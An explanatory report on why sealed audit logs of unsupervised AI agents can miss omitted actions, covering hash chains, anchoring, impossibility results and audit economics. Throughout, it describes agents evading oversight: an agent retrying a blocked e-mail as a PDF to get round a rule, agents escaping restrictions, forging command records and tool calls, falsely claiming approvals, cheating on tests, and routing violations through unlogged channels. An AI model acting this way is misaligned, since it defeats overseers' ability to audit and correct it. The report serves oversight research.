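# Completeness of audit records for unsupervised AI workflows: what goes unrecorded, and why sealing only some steps gives false assurance

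## How an unsupervised agent's run is recorded, and by whom

An audit record of an AI agent's run is the stored account of what the agent did, including which files it read, which databases it queried, which messages it sent, and when. Companies keep these records in case a customer reports a leak, a supplier disputes a payment, or a regulator asks whether a required approval took place. When an agent works overnight or in the background with no one watching, the record is often the only account of the run. It can mislead if someone alters it afterwards or if an action was never recorded. Well-established cryptographic methods guard against the first problem but cannot reveal the second.

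An *agent* here is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts by using tools such as a command shell, a database or an e-mail service. The model only produces text, so to use a tool it outputs a *tool call*, which names the tool and supplies its arguments (for an e-mail, the recipient, subject and attachment). Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then outputs another call or finishes. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses *harness* for the software loop that sends the model its input, handles its tool calls and determines when the run ends. Every call and result passes through the harness, so it is the convenient place to write a log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, define the harness as the software that both calls the tools and records what happened. They found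 that only the harness wrote the record in all sixteen agent frameworks they examined.

### One overnight run

In this invented example, a scheduler at a wholesale firm starts an agent at one in the morning, when nobody is at work, to remind a customer about overdue invoices.

At 01:02 the agent reads a folder of correspondence with the customer. At 01:04 it queries the accounts database for unpaid invoices. At 01:07 it hands a subtask to a second agent, which matches payments to invoices and returns a spreadsheet. At 01:15 the model outputs a call to the e-mail tool with that spreadsheet attached. The firm forbids e-mailing spreadsheets that contain bank account numbers, so the harness refuses the call. At 01:16 the model outputs a second call, to the same address, using the e-mail tool's option to attach the file as a PDF. The rule covers only spreadsheets, so the harness runs the call.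 The e-mail leaves through the firm's mail gateway, the server that all its outgoing mail must pass through.

Several components could have written an entry at each step, and usually only some of them do.

| Step | Could write an entry | Normally writes one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 01:02 folder read | Harness, file tool, operating system | Harness; the operating system only if an administrator has turned on file auditing |
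| 01:04 database query | Harness, database tool, database server | Harness; the server often only if an administrator has turned on query logging |
| 01:07 handover | Both agents' harnesses, any service that carries messages between them | Each harness for its own part, often with no link between the two |
| 01:15 refused e-mail | Harness, the model's provider | Harness, if any component does |
| 01:16 sent e-mail | Harness, e-mail tool, mail gateway, recipient's mail server | Harness, gateway and recipient's server |

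The sent e-mail could have been recorded by the most parties because it passed through systems that other people run. The e-mail refused at 01:15 could have been recorded by the fewest because it never left the harness, so the gateway and the recipient's server had nothing to record. Outside the harness, only the company that runs the model might have a record, since its servers produced the text of the call and may have stored a copy.

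Yet the refusal is the entry an investigator would most want. If the log shows only the 01:16 e-mail, the investigator sees a routine reminder with a PDF attached. The 01:15 refusal is a reason to open the PDF and look for bank account numbers. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail and the agent retries with modified content. The paper points out that without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that circumvented the policy. It also reports that current logs rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers as identifiable phases of a run.

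Some harnesses leave refusals out of their records. Dai and colleagues describe one, SWE-agent, which is widely used for programming tasks and accepts one tool call per turn. When a model's reply contains three calls, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call. The record it saves omits both the reply and the refusal, though every entry it does contain is true and in order.

The handover at 01:07 could also leave a gap in the record. If the second agent's harness logs its own database queries but the first agent's harness does not log the delegation, the record will show the queries without the reason for them. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows that Agent B called an outside service but not that Agent A initiated the task, so a reader can identify which agent made the call but cannot trace responsibility further back.

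The number of possible writers matters less than their independence. A file or e-mail tool often runs inside the harness's own process, under the control of the same team, so its log would share most of the harness's faults. A mail gateway that another department operates would keep a more independent log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires anyone making a checkable claim about an agent to name the writer of each record, arguing that trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

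### Three questions about a record

The employee who opens the log at eight in the morning can ask whether anyone has changed it since the run. The log has *integrity* if its entries are as the harness wrote them, with none altered, removed or reordered.

Two cryptographic tools serve this purpose. One is the *cryptographic hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short output of fixed length. According to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, approved functions should make it computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a given output, or to find two different inputs that produce the same output. Anyone who has kept a file's hash can therefore check later that the file is unchanged, without having kept a copy. Hashes also let two parties compare files they never exchanged. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, a firm's mail gateway computes the hash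 of every attachment it delivers, and a match with the hash in the agent's log shows that both entries concern the same document.

A *digital signature* is a value that the signer computes from the data, normally from its hash, with a secret key. Anyone who holds the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *one-way hash algorithm* glossary entry, signatures authenticate the signer and let others detect changes made after signing. They don't protect against errors made before signing, so a false entry that the harness writes and then signs still has a valid signature.

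Financial auditors have separate terms for whether recorded entries were true when they were made and whether any entries are missing. In International Standard on Auditing 315, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sorts the ways accounts can be wrong into "assertions", the claims that accounts implicitly make. The Australian auditing standards board's version, ASA 315 (AUASB, 2020), defines *occurrence* to mean that "transactions and events that have been recorded or disclosed have occurred" and pertain to the entity. *Completeness* means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded".

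Occurrence still has two parts when applied to agents. The e-mail in the log must have been sent, and this agent must have sent it. The second part is harder to establish when the agent and several employees share one mail account. Completeness means that everything that "should have been" recorded was recorded, so someone must first decide what the record is supposed to cover.

The wholesale firm's log could fail on any one of these counts while passing on the others. If an administrator changes the recipient's address in the 01:16 entry later that morning, the log loses its integrity, even though the original entry was true and nothing was missing. If the harness writes "sent" as soon as it passes the message to an e-mail tool, and the tool crashes before sending it, the entry fails on occurrence, even though nobody has altered it. If the 01:15 refusal has no entry, the log is incomplete,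 even though every line in it is true and unaltered.

An omission also counts as tampering if the entry was written and later deleted. If someone deletes the refusal at breakfast time, the log loses both integrity and completeness, and a hash of the full log, stored elsewhere overnight, would expose the deletion. But if the harness never wrote the entry at 01:15, the hash was computed from a log that already lacked it, so it still matches and doesn't reveal the omission.

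Dai and colleagues use a related division when they alter records for their experiments. They remove a unit (an omission), change one (a rewrite) or add one that never happened (a fabrication). Omissions concern completeness, and fabrications occurrence. A rewrite, such as a failing test logged as passing, comes closest to another assertion in ISA 315, *accuracy*, which means that the details of a recorded event are right.

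### Two directions of testing

Auditors test occurrence and completeness by working in opposite directions. The accountancy body ACCA teaches this to its students using sales as an example. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and traces each one back to the invoice, the dispatch note and the customer's order. If those documents don't exist, the sale may be fictitious. To test completeness, the auditor picks a sample of customer orders and traces them forward, through dispatch notes and invoices, to the ledger. If the firm fulfilled an order but the sale isn't in the ledger, the ledger is incomplete.

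The general rule appears in ASA 330, the Australian counterpart of ISA 330. The AUASB suggests that auditors test occurrence by selecting from the items a reported figure contains, and completeness by selecting from the items they would expect it to contain. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) opened a public consultation on proposed revisions to ISA 330 and its standards on audit evidence and analytical procedures. ISA 315, which defines occurrence and completeness, is not one of the three.

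Let *A* be the set of actions that the agent took and that the record should cover, and let *R* be the set of actions that the entries describe. The record satisfies occurrence if every action it describes took place (*R* ⊆ *A*), and completeness if it describes every action it should cover (*A* ⊆ *R*). An omission is an action in *A* but not in *R*, so no sample drawn from *R* can contain one. An auditor who verifies every entry in the log therefore learns nothing about omissions. To test completeness, the auditor needs a list of actions that does not come from the log.

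For the overnight run, testing from the books to the world means checking the gateway's log for a delivery that matches the 01:16 entry in the harness's log. Testing from the world to the books means checking the harness's log for every message the gateway delivered from the agent's account that night.

Zhao describes a case in which the second search finds a discrepancy. A signed and hash-chained agent log (each entry contains a hash of the one before) passes verification and lists three external e-mails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth e-mail by a path that the harness does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Determining which of these happened requires another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it.

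Most business transactions have another party who also keeps records, so a check of a firm's books can start from many documents outside them. Suppliers, for example, send statements of what the firm owes them, drawn from their own ledgers. For this reason, ACCA describes reconciling a firm's payables with suppliers' statements as primarily a test of completeness. Zhao observes that an agent's log has no such counterpart by default.

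AUASB notes in ASA 330 that when a firm conducts its business through an IT system and no documentation of transactions exists outside it, the auditor may be unable to get enough evidence by examining transactions alone and must then test the relevant controls. For an agent, that would mean checking whether the recording mechanism could let an action take place without producing an entry, and what happens when the log is unavailable.

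### No witness to ask

Without a supervisor, an auditor also has fewer other sources of evidence. AUASB lists the procedures open to an auditor as inspection, observation, enquiry, confirmation, recalculation, re-performance and analytical procedures. The auditor cannot observe the overnight run after it has happened. Enquiry means asking people, and nobody saw the 01:15 refusal. An employee watching the screen might have remembered it, and the gap in the log would then have mattered less.

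Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for recording it. A language model keeps no memory of a run beyond what the harness stores and loads into its next input. If someone asks it in the morning what it did overnight, it answers from the same incomplete log and may fill the gap with something plausible. Re-performance is also weak evidence, because a model's outputs can vary between runs and the database has changed in the meantime, so a second run that meets no refusal does little to show whether the first one did.

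An investigator can verify a log's hashes by recalculating them and can use analytical procedures to flag a night with oddly few entries, but neither method recovers the content of a missing step. That requires confirmation from outside the harness. The gateway's records can confirm the e-mail that left at 01:16. The harness refused another e-mail a minute earlier, before it reached the gateway, so the model's provider is the only outside party that could confirm it, if it kept a copy and is willing to share it.

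## What a seal proves, and why a partly sealed record misleads

Suppose the wholesale firm wants to be sure that nobody changes its agent's log between the overnight run and the morning. The usual device is a *hash chain*, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. Let eᵢ be the i-th entry, H a cryptographic hash function, and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Starting from a fixed value h₀, such as a string of zeros, the harness computes

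hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

and stores each hash beside its entry.

### A chain of four entries

Assume that the firm's harness, like SWE-agent, leaves refusals out of its record. The agent made five tool calls that night, but the log has four entries:

```
h₁ = H(h₀ || e₁)    e₁: 01:02  read the correspondence folder
h₂ = H(h₁ || e₂)    e₂: 01:04  queried the unpaid invoices
h₃ = H(h₂ || e₃)    e₃: 01:07  handed a subtask to a second agent
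h₄ = H(h₃ || e₄)    e₄: 01:16  e-mailed a PDF to the customer
```

To check the log, a reader repeats the four calculations and compares the results with the stored hashes. If an administrator changed e₂, the reader's h₂ differs from the stored one. If the administrator deleted e₂ along with its hash, the reader computes H(h₁ || e₃), but the harness computed H(h₂ || e₃), so the mismatch appears at e₃.

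These checks catch only a careless administrator. The hash function is public, so someone who can edit e₂ can also recompute and replace h₂, h₃ and h₄, which gives a false but consistent chain. Removing the newest entries is even easier. If the administrator deletes e₃ and e₄ with their hashes, the remaining two entries form a valid chain.

The remedy in both cases is to give a copy of the latest hash to someone the log's writer doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. This copy is called an *anchor* or checkpoint. Each hash depends on the one before it, so the auditor needs only this one short value to detect a later change to any entry up to that point. If the auditor received h₄ at two in the morning, the log that the firm produces at eight must give the same value at its fourth entry.

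| What happens to the log | Check of the chain alone | Check against the anchored h₄ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits e₂ and leaves the hashes as they were | Fails at e₂ | Fails |
| Someone deletes e₂ | Fails at e₃ | Fails |
| Someone cuts off e₃ and e₄ | Passes | Fails, because the log no longer reaches h₄ |
| Someone edits e₂ and recomputes the whole chain | Passes | Fails, because the new h₄ differs |
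| The harness never enters the 01:15 refusal | Passes | Passes |

Only the missing refusal passes both checks, because the auditor holds the correct hash of an incomplete log. Numbering the entries wouldn't reveal the omission if the harness assigns each number as it writes, because it would number these four from one to four. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) makes the general point that a verifier can't check an event that nobody durably wrote.

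The anchor also protects entries only after the auditor receives it. Between 01:16 and 02:00 an administrator could have rewritten the log, and the auditor would have received the hash of the rewritten version.

### Protecting the newest entries

Cryptographers worked on this problem long before AI agents existed, usually assuming that an intruder takes over the machine that stores the logs. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that requires little computation and stops the intruder from reading entries written before the break-in, or from modifying or destroying them without detection.

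Their method adds secret keys to the chain. According to the summary in *EmLog* (2017), each entry carries a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short value that only someone with the right key can compute. The machine and a trusted verifier share the first key, and after each entry the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key. If it also erases the old keys, an intruder finds only the current one. The intruder can't compute earlier keys from it, but the verifier can derive them all from the first key.

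*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in long loops, gives a short proof that a keyed chain with a secure MAC reveals edits and reordering by anyone without the key. If a forger's altered log passed the check, everything before the first changed entry would match the original, including the previous code. The forger would therefore have produced a valid code for an input that the key holder never processed, which a secure MAC rules out.

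This argument does not cover cutting off the end of the log, because every remaining entry is genuine and there is no first altered entry to examine. Detecting the cut requires a checkpoint that fixes the log's length, and the guarantee in *Safety Does Not Compose* excludes entries written after the latest checkpoint. In its design, those entries span at most one iteration of the agent's loop.

Ma and Tsudik named this the *truncation attack*, according to *No Decision Without a Record*. In their remedy, which *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes, the machine folds each new entry's code into a single running code and discards the individual ones. An intruder who wants to drop the last ten entries then needs the running code as it stood ten entries ago, which the machine no longer has. Blass and Noubir later found that an intruder could get around such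 defences by deleting recent entries and then crashing the machine, so that the damaged log looks like the result of a power failure. According to the 2019 paper, they showed that every secure logging system at the time was vulnerable. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), which presents a system called Nitro, still lists truncation first among the attacks it analyses, and reports that Nitro fully prevents it.

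All these methods depend on the machine behaving properly until someone breaks into it. But an agent's operator may have had a motive to alter the log from the start, and may also hold the keys. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) covers the case of an untrusted logger. Auditors challenge the logger to prove that particular events are still in the log and that the current log agrees with what they saw earlier. With a simple chain, such a proof could require reading every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so the length of a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length and is roughly twenty hashes for a million entries. In their benchmarks, the system handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

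In their threat model, however, Crosby and Wallach trust the clients, which are the programs that submit events to the logger. With an AI agent, the harness is the client. Auditors can challenge the logger to establish that it kept everything the harness submitted, but this won't reveal events the harness left out.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds these parts into a recorder for AI agents and measures what each contributes. The recorder intercepts every tool call that passes through it and writes an event with eight fields, including the call the model proposed, any policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It encodes each event in a format with strict rules on ordering and numbers, because two different encodings of the same event would produce different hashes and a false alarm.

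The recorder chains the events and groups every hundred of them into an *epoch*. Within an epoch, it hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains, the *Merkle root* Mₜ. It then computes an epoch root Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁), so the epochs form a second chain, which breaks if an epoch is missing. The recorder posts this 32-byte epoch root to a public blockchain as the anchor, and no event content leaves the firm.

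To test detection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at its end. They repeated the test as they added each layer.

| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle epochs | With blockchain anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
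| Reorder events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The 90% figures reflect that the chain missed one position in ten, the final event. In this design, each event stores its predecessor's hash but not its own, so no later hash can reveal a change to the last event. In a *fork*, the operator keeps two histories with a common beginning and shows a different one to each party. Both pass verification, and only comparing them with the anchored roots exposes the second.

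The overhead was small. With every layer on, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. Building and signing the blockchain transaction at the end of an epoch took about 30 milliseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues used transactions on a test network to project that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main chain and $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks that settle on it. Shorter epochs shrink the unanchored stretch at the end of the log. For an agent that produces one event a second, ten-event epochs cut that stretch from 100 seconds to 10 and raise the price on the cheaper network to $22.95.

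Many firms won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audit. Parties who have agreed on an auditor in advance may do better with a timestamping authority or a *transparency log*, an append-only public log that a third party runs. A public blockchain is worthwhile when parties in a dispute never agreed whom to trust. None of these anchors can restore a lost log, since a hash doesn't contain the entries. An operator can weaken any of them by anchoring late, unless someone outside watches for the delay.

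Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal. Their recorder guarantees "integrity of recorded events, not that all events reach the recorder". All four attacks in the test tamper with events that the recorder had already received, so the 100% rates don't apply to omissions. If an action bypasses the recorder, the epoch still closes normally with the events that did arrive. The verifier can return *verified*, *tampered* or *incomplete*, but it would return *verified* for a log that never received the 01:15 refusal.

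### Two histories with the same log

Bindschaedler and colleagues call this a fundamental boundary of software-based audit. Zhao proves a version of it for claims of the form "every action of this kind complied with that policy". An auditor applies a decision rule to the available records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

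The model has two kinds of writer. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway under another team's control, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge its records. A *world* is a possible history of the period, including its records, that fits these assumptions.

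The proof starts with a lemma. Suppose a claim is true in one world and false in another, but the auditor has the same records in both. The verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them, which leaves "undecidable".

The coverage result is that if a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported", however many entries the auditor examines. For any world in which the claim is true, there is another with the same records and one added violating action, which the audited party left out of its log. The claim is false in that second world, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

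Zhao's integrity result shows that signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the audited party's entries do not help detect an omitted action. The omitted action changes neither the entries nor the checkpoint, so every seal verifies whether or not the action happened.

In the overnight run, for example, the claim that the agent never tried to e-mail a spreadsheet containing bank account numbers is true if its only attempt was the compliant one at 01:16. The claim is false if the harness had also refused an attempt to send those numbers at 01:15 and left it out of the log. Both cases produce the same four entries, the same h₄ at the auditor's office and the same delivery in the gateway's log. The gateway is independent and accurate, but the refused call never reached it, so its log can help support a claim about delivered e-mails but not one about attempts.

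Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In Zhao's teaching case, the policy says that a person must approve each external e-mail with an attachment in advance, and a separate authorization server keeps the approvals. The mail gateway shows that one such e-mail went out, and the agent's log confirms that the agent sent it, but the server has no approval for it. This e-mail refutes the claim that every e-mail complied, whatever else is missing from the agent's log. To support the claim, the auditor would have to account for every external e-mail with an attachment that month.

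Even the refutation depends on one complete record. For another e-mail in the case, the firm had lost an hour of the authorization server's log in a storage migration. The surviving records show no approval, but one may have existed, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". Auditors can treat a missing approval as a violation only if the log that should hold it is complete for the relevant period.

The results give only necessary conditions. An independent record alone doesn't justify "supported", and Zhao notes that sufficient conditions would have to include more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

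### If the writer also invents entries

Recent evidence contradicts Zhao's assumption that the audited party never records an action it didn't take. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, report that an independent investigation found some of the agents had developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions other than those they took. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation by Wijk and colleagues that found false tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts.

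Agents also make false statements in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that some agents falsely claimed a reviewing agent had approved their changes. If a harness copies such a claim into an approval field, the log will contain an approval that nobody gave.

Zhao's impossibility results hold even without the assumption that the audited party never invents entries. They require only one possible world in which that party omits a violation, and allowing invented entries adds possible worlds without removing that one. Any rule that could not soundly return "supported" under the assumption therefore still cannot do so without it.

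Refutation is more fragile because Zhao's argument that one exception is enough depends on the recorded action having really happened. If the agent can invent entries, its own log no longer proves that, and the refutation has to rest on entries written by the gateway or another independent writer. An agent has little obvious reason to invent its own violation, so an entry that incriminates it may still deserve some weight, but such an entry could also come from a fault in the harness or from someone else with access to the log.

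A false tool call does more damage when it hides a real one. Suppose an agent searches a server for passwords, but the log shows it listing the files in a folder. Leaving out the search is an omission, which Zhao's model allows, but adding the file listing is a fabrication, which it excludes. The false entry fills the gap in time and keeps the number of entries normal, so an analyst looking for suspiciously quiet stretches wouldn't notice one. If the harness later seals the log, it seals the false entry like any other. Zhao cites the experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications.

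### How much a clean record should reassure

Even when a claim is undecidable, the firm's manager must still decide whether to let the agent run again tonight. A log with no violations in it is some evidence that nothing went wrong, and Bayes' theorem gives the strength of that evidence.

Let p be the probability, before anyone reads the log, that the run included a violation. Let c be the probability that the log would show the violation if there was one. A run without a violation always leaves a clean log in this calculation, and a run with one leaves a clean log with probability 1 − c. After reading a clean log, the manager should therefore put the probability of a violation at

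p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p).

If p = 10%, then out of 1,000 nights, 100 include a violation and 900 do not. With c = 0.9, ten of the nights with a violation leave clean logs, so they account for 10 of the 910 clean logs, or 1.1%. With c = 0.2, they account for 80 of 980, or 8.2%. In this second case the manager learns almost nothing from a clean log, since the estimate before reading it was already 10%.

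The formula has no term for the strength of the seal. It does rely on the assumption that a recorded violation is still in the log when the manager reads it, which a seal helps justify. The seal's effect is clearer if c is split into two factors, the chance that the harness wrote the entry and the chance that the entry survived or its removal would be noticed. A perfect seal raises the second factor to 1. If half of all incriminating entries could disappear without trace before sealing, and the harness records 90% of violations, a perfect seal lowers the manager's estimate from 5.8% to 1.1%. If the harness records only 20%, the same seal lowers it from 9.1% to 8.2%.

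The 10% prior is only illustrative. Zhang found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of the coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in about the same share. With p = 2%, the probability of a violation after a clean log is 0.2% if c = 0.9, and 1.6% if c = 0.2. These are small risks for one night. Over 1,000 runs, though, 20 would include a violation, and with c = 0.2 the logs would miss 16 of them. Zhang's figure may be too low as a prior, because it comes from session transcripts and can't include misconduct that left no trace in them.

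The value of c is the log's coverage of violations, which can be much lower than its coverage of all actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions, 980 through tools that the harness logs and 20 through a command shell that nobody logs. The log covers 98% of actions, but if eight violations in ten go through the shell, c is 0.2. With p = 10%, a clean log then lowers the estimate to 8.2%. That is about 37 times the 0.2% a manager would get by using c = 0.98, even if every logged action carries a perfect seal.

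Violations can easily cluster this way even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything. Firms tend to put policy checks and logging on the routes they expect agents to use. When a check blocks an action, an agent that persists will try another route, which may have no checks or logging. If the harness also doesn't log the blocked attempt, the record lacks the clearest sign that the agent was persisting.

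### Concealment and the limits of auditing

An agent that does try to avoid detection lowers c further. Gans and Holden study this case in an October 2026 working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action. If it picks the unauthorized one, it also chooses how much to conceal, for example by rewriting a command history or sending a step through a less closely logged part of the system. The *provider*, the company that trains and runs the agent, commits in advance to a random draw that decides which evaluation the agent faces, and the agent knows the odds and responds to them. The provider also chooses the agent's training objective and the size of the sanctions.

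For a given violation, let g be the agent's gain, measured in whatever its training rewards. Let k(x) be the agent's cost of concealing the violation to degree x, d(x) the chance that an audit still detects it, and S the sanction. Violating doesn't pay if the audit probability a satisfies

a ≥ (g − k(x)) / (d(x) · S)

for every degree of concealment available. A larger sanction lowers the necessary audit probability. This is the classic argument in the economics of crime for rare inspections with heavy penalties.

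Concealment complicates the argument, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a violation is worth 10 points to the agent and carries a sanction of 100. An audit always detects an open violation, but the agent can give up 4 points to conceal it, which cuts the chance that an audit detects it to 10%.

| Audit probability | Expected value of violating openly | Expected value of violating and concealing | The agent's best choice | Chance that a violation is caught |
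| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 | Violate openly | 2% |
| 10% | 10 − 10 = 0 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Violate and conceal | 1% |
| 70% | 10 − 70 = −60 | 6 − 7 = −1 | Comply | No violation |

Raising the audit probability from 2% to 10% halves the chance of catching this agent. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stricter auditing deters some agents, but those that still violate conceal more, so the rate at which auditors catch them can fall. The harm they do to third parties can also rise. Stricter auditing therefore has opposing effects on how far a reader can trust a clean log, because it lowers p, as fewer agents violate, but can also lower c for the violations that remain.

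If concealment can erase the evidence completely, d(x) is zero, and no audit probability or sanction will deter an agent that gains more than it loses by erasing the evidence. Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn whether it will be audited before it acts, and the provider can set sanctions larger than the loss of the task's reward. When evidence can disappear, the provider has to make concealment harder or violations less rewarding, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when it finds no authorized solution.

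Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the July 2026 incident. Most of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were ones no OpenAI model had solved. The grader gave credit only for a correct answer, and the worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification from the task, so an unauthorized attempt could never leave them worse off than stopping. Many had already obtained the answers by unauthorized means, but they kept attacking other systems to find ways to defeat a check they expected on their methods. OpenAI's grader made no such check. The evidence of the main violation survived attempts to alter it. In Gans and Holden's analysis, the failures were the size of the sanction and the use of a grader fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked.

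How well the model describes real agents depends on whether they weigh gains and sanctions as it assumes. Gans and Holden note that a sanction on paper need not change how an agent ranks its options, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's computers to do so. Simple instructions may also matter. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports experiments in which several models cheated on programming tasks by tailoring their code to the tests or editing the test files. When a single sentence stated the rule against this, every model stopped cheating, whether or not it was under pressure to pass. The agents in those experiments could not tamper with their logs, so the results don't show whether such a sentence would also prevent concealment.

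Gans and Holden's model has a separate audit requirement for each channel through which an agent can act, so it applies directly to partial sealing. Deterring every type of agent is possible only if the requirement is finite for every channel. Suppose the wholesale firm anchors its e-mail and database logs every minute, but keeps the shell's command history in a file that the agent can edit. If the agent gains more from a violation in the shell than it loses by erasing the record, no amount of auditing will deter it from using the shell. Better seals on the e-mail and database logs would only give it more reason to use the shell instead.

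## Defining what the record is supposed to cover

The harness's log of the overnight run holds four entries. Nobody can say whether it is complete without knowing what the wholesale firm meant it to contain. The *boundary* of a record is the stated set of actions, actors and period that the record is supposed to cover, and its *coverage* is the share of actions inside the boundary that have an entry. Suppose that the second agent made three database queries while matching payments to invoices, and that only its own harness logged them. The coverage of the first agent's log then depends on which boundary the firm states:

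| Stated boundary | Actions inside it | With an entry | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every tool call by either agent | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Every tool call by the first agent | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Every tool call that the first agent's harness ran | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Every e-mail the first agent sent | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The log is the same file in all four rows, so an operator can make a record "complete" by defining its scope as whatever the harness happens to log.

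A record can only be judged complete against an *expectation model*, a definition of the events that should leave a record, as Brömme argues in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026). Brömme measures coverage as C = M / N, where N is the number of events that a policy requires the record to hold and M is the number of those events with at least one validated entry. N must not come from the log alone, because if the firm counts the four entries and uses four as N, C is 1 no matter what the harness left out.

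In a fixed workflow, the specification may give N directly, for example one approval for each of ten large payments. An agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can say in advance how many e-mails it should send. The firm can only define which e-mails count and then get N from another record, such as the mail gateway's log.

### Which actions count

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, counts a tool call as an action if it changes the state of the agent's environment or sends data out. Under this definition, the folder read and the database query in the overnight run don't count. Neither does the e-mail refused at 01:15, because it changed nothing and was never sent. The definition suits Theodoro's experiments, which estimate how many effective actions the logs missed, but a firm that used it to decide what to record would leave out the refused e-mail, the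 entry an investigator most needs.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), offers a finer scale, with twelve classes of action ranked by how reversible and consequential they are. Reading data is class A1, contacting outsiders A7 and moving funds A9. The top class, A12, covers creating sub-agents and giving credentials to another agent. On this scale the handover at 01:07 ranks above the e-mail at 01:16, though the firm might have regarded it as internal bookkeeping. Reads rank lowest, but the draft rates the sensitivity of the data separately, which would matter to a firm worried about bank account numbers.

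Other schemes use fewer categories. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action on whether anyone can reverse it, whether it reaches beyond the user's own files and messages, and whether it gives someone new access or capabilities. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the developer labels each tool in advance as pure calculation, read, write or destructive. A firm could then require an entry for every call to a write or destructive tool. These labels take little effort to assign, but they fit a command shell poorly because the same shell can list a folder or erase it.

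The firm must also decide whether to count calls or the operations inside them. Theodoro gave an agent a batch tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. The agent took 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, and a second model took 97% of its actions that way. The harness and a gateway both logged each batch as one call with the script's text attached. A log can therefore include every call without itemising most of the actions.

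Recording only the results would miss work that the agent later undid. In another of Theodoro's experiments, later tasks corrected, reverted or deleted what earlier ones had done, and 38% to 41% of actions left nothing in the final state. If the overnight agent had created a file at 01:05 and deleted it at 01:10, someone checking the folder at eight would find no sign of it.

Brömme's list of events that must be recorded includes rejected approvals, privileged tool calls, access to external systems and policy exceptions. Whether to record repeated failed tool calls depends on an assessment of risk. In the overnight run, a rule rather than a person refused the e-mail, so a firm that adopts this list should explicitly add automatic refusals.

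### Which actors, and over what period

If an agent can delegate, a record that covers only that agent omits the work it hands over. Hsu and colleagues point out that a group of agents can carry out an action that no member could alone. For example, one retrieves the data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. They therefore require a description of how the agents communicate and what each may delegate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping such records coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents.

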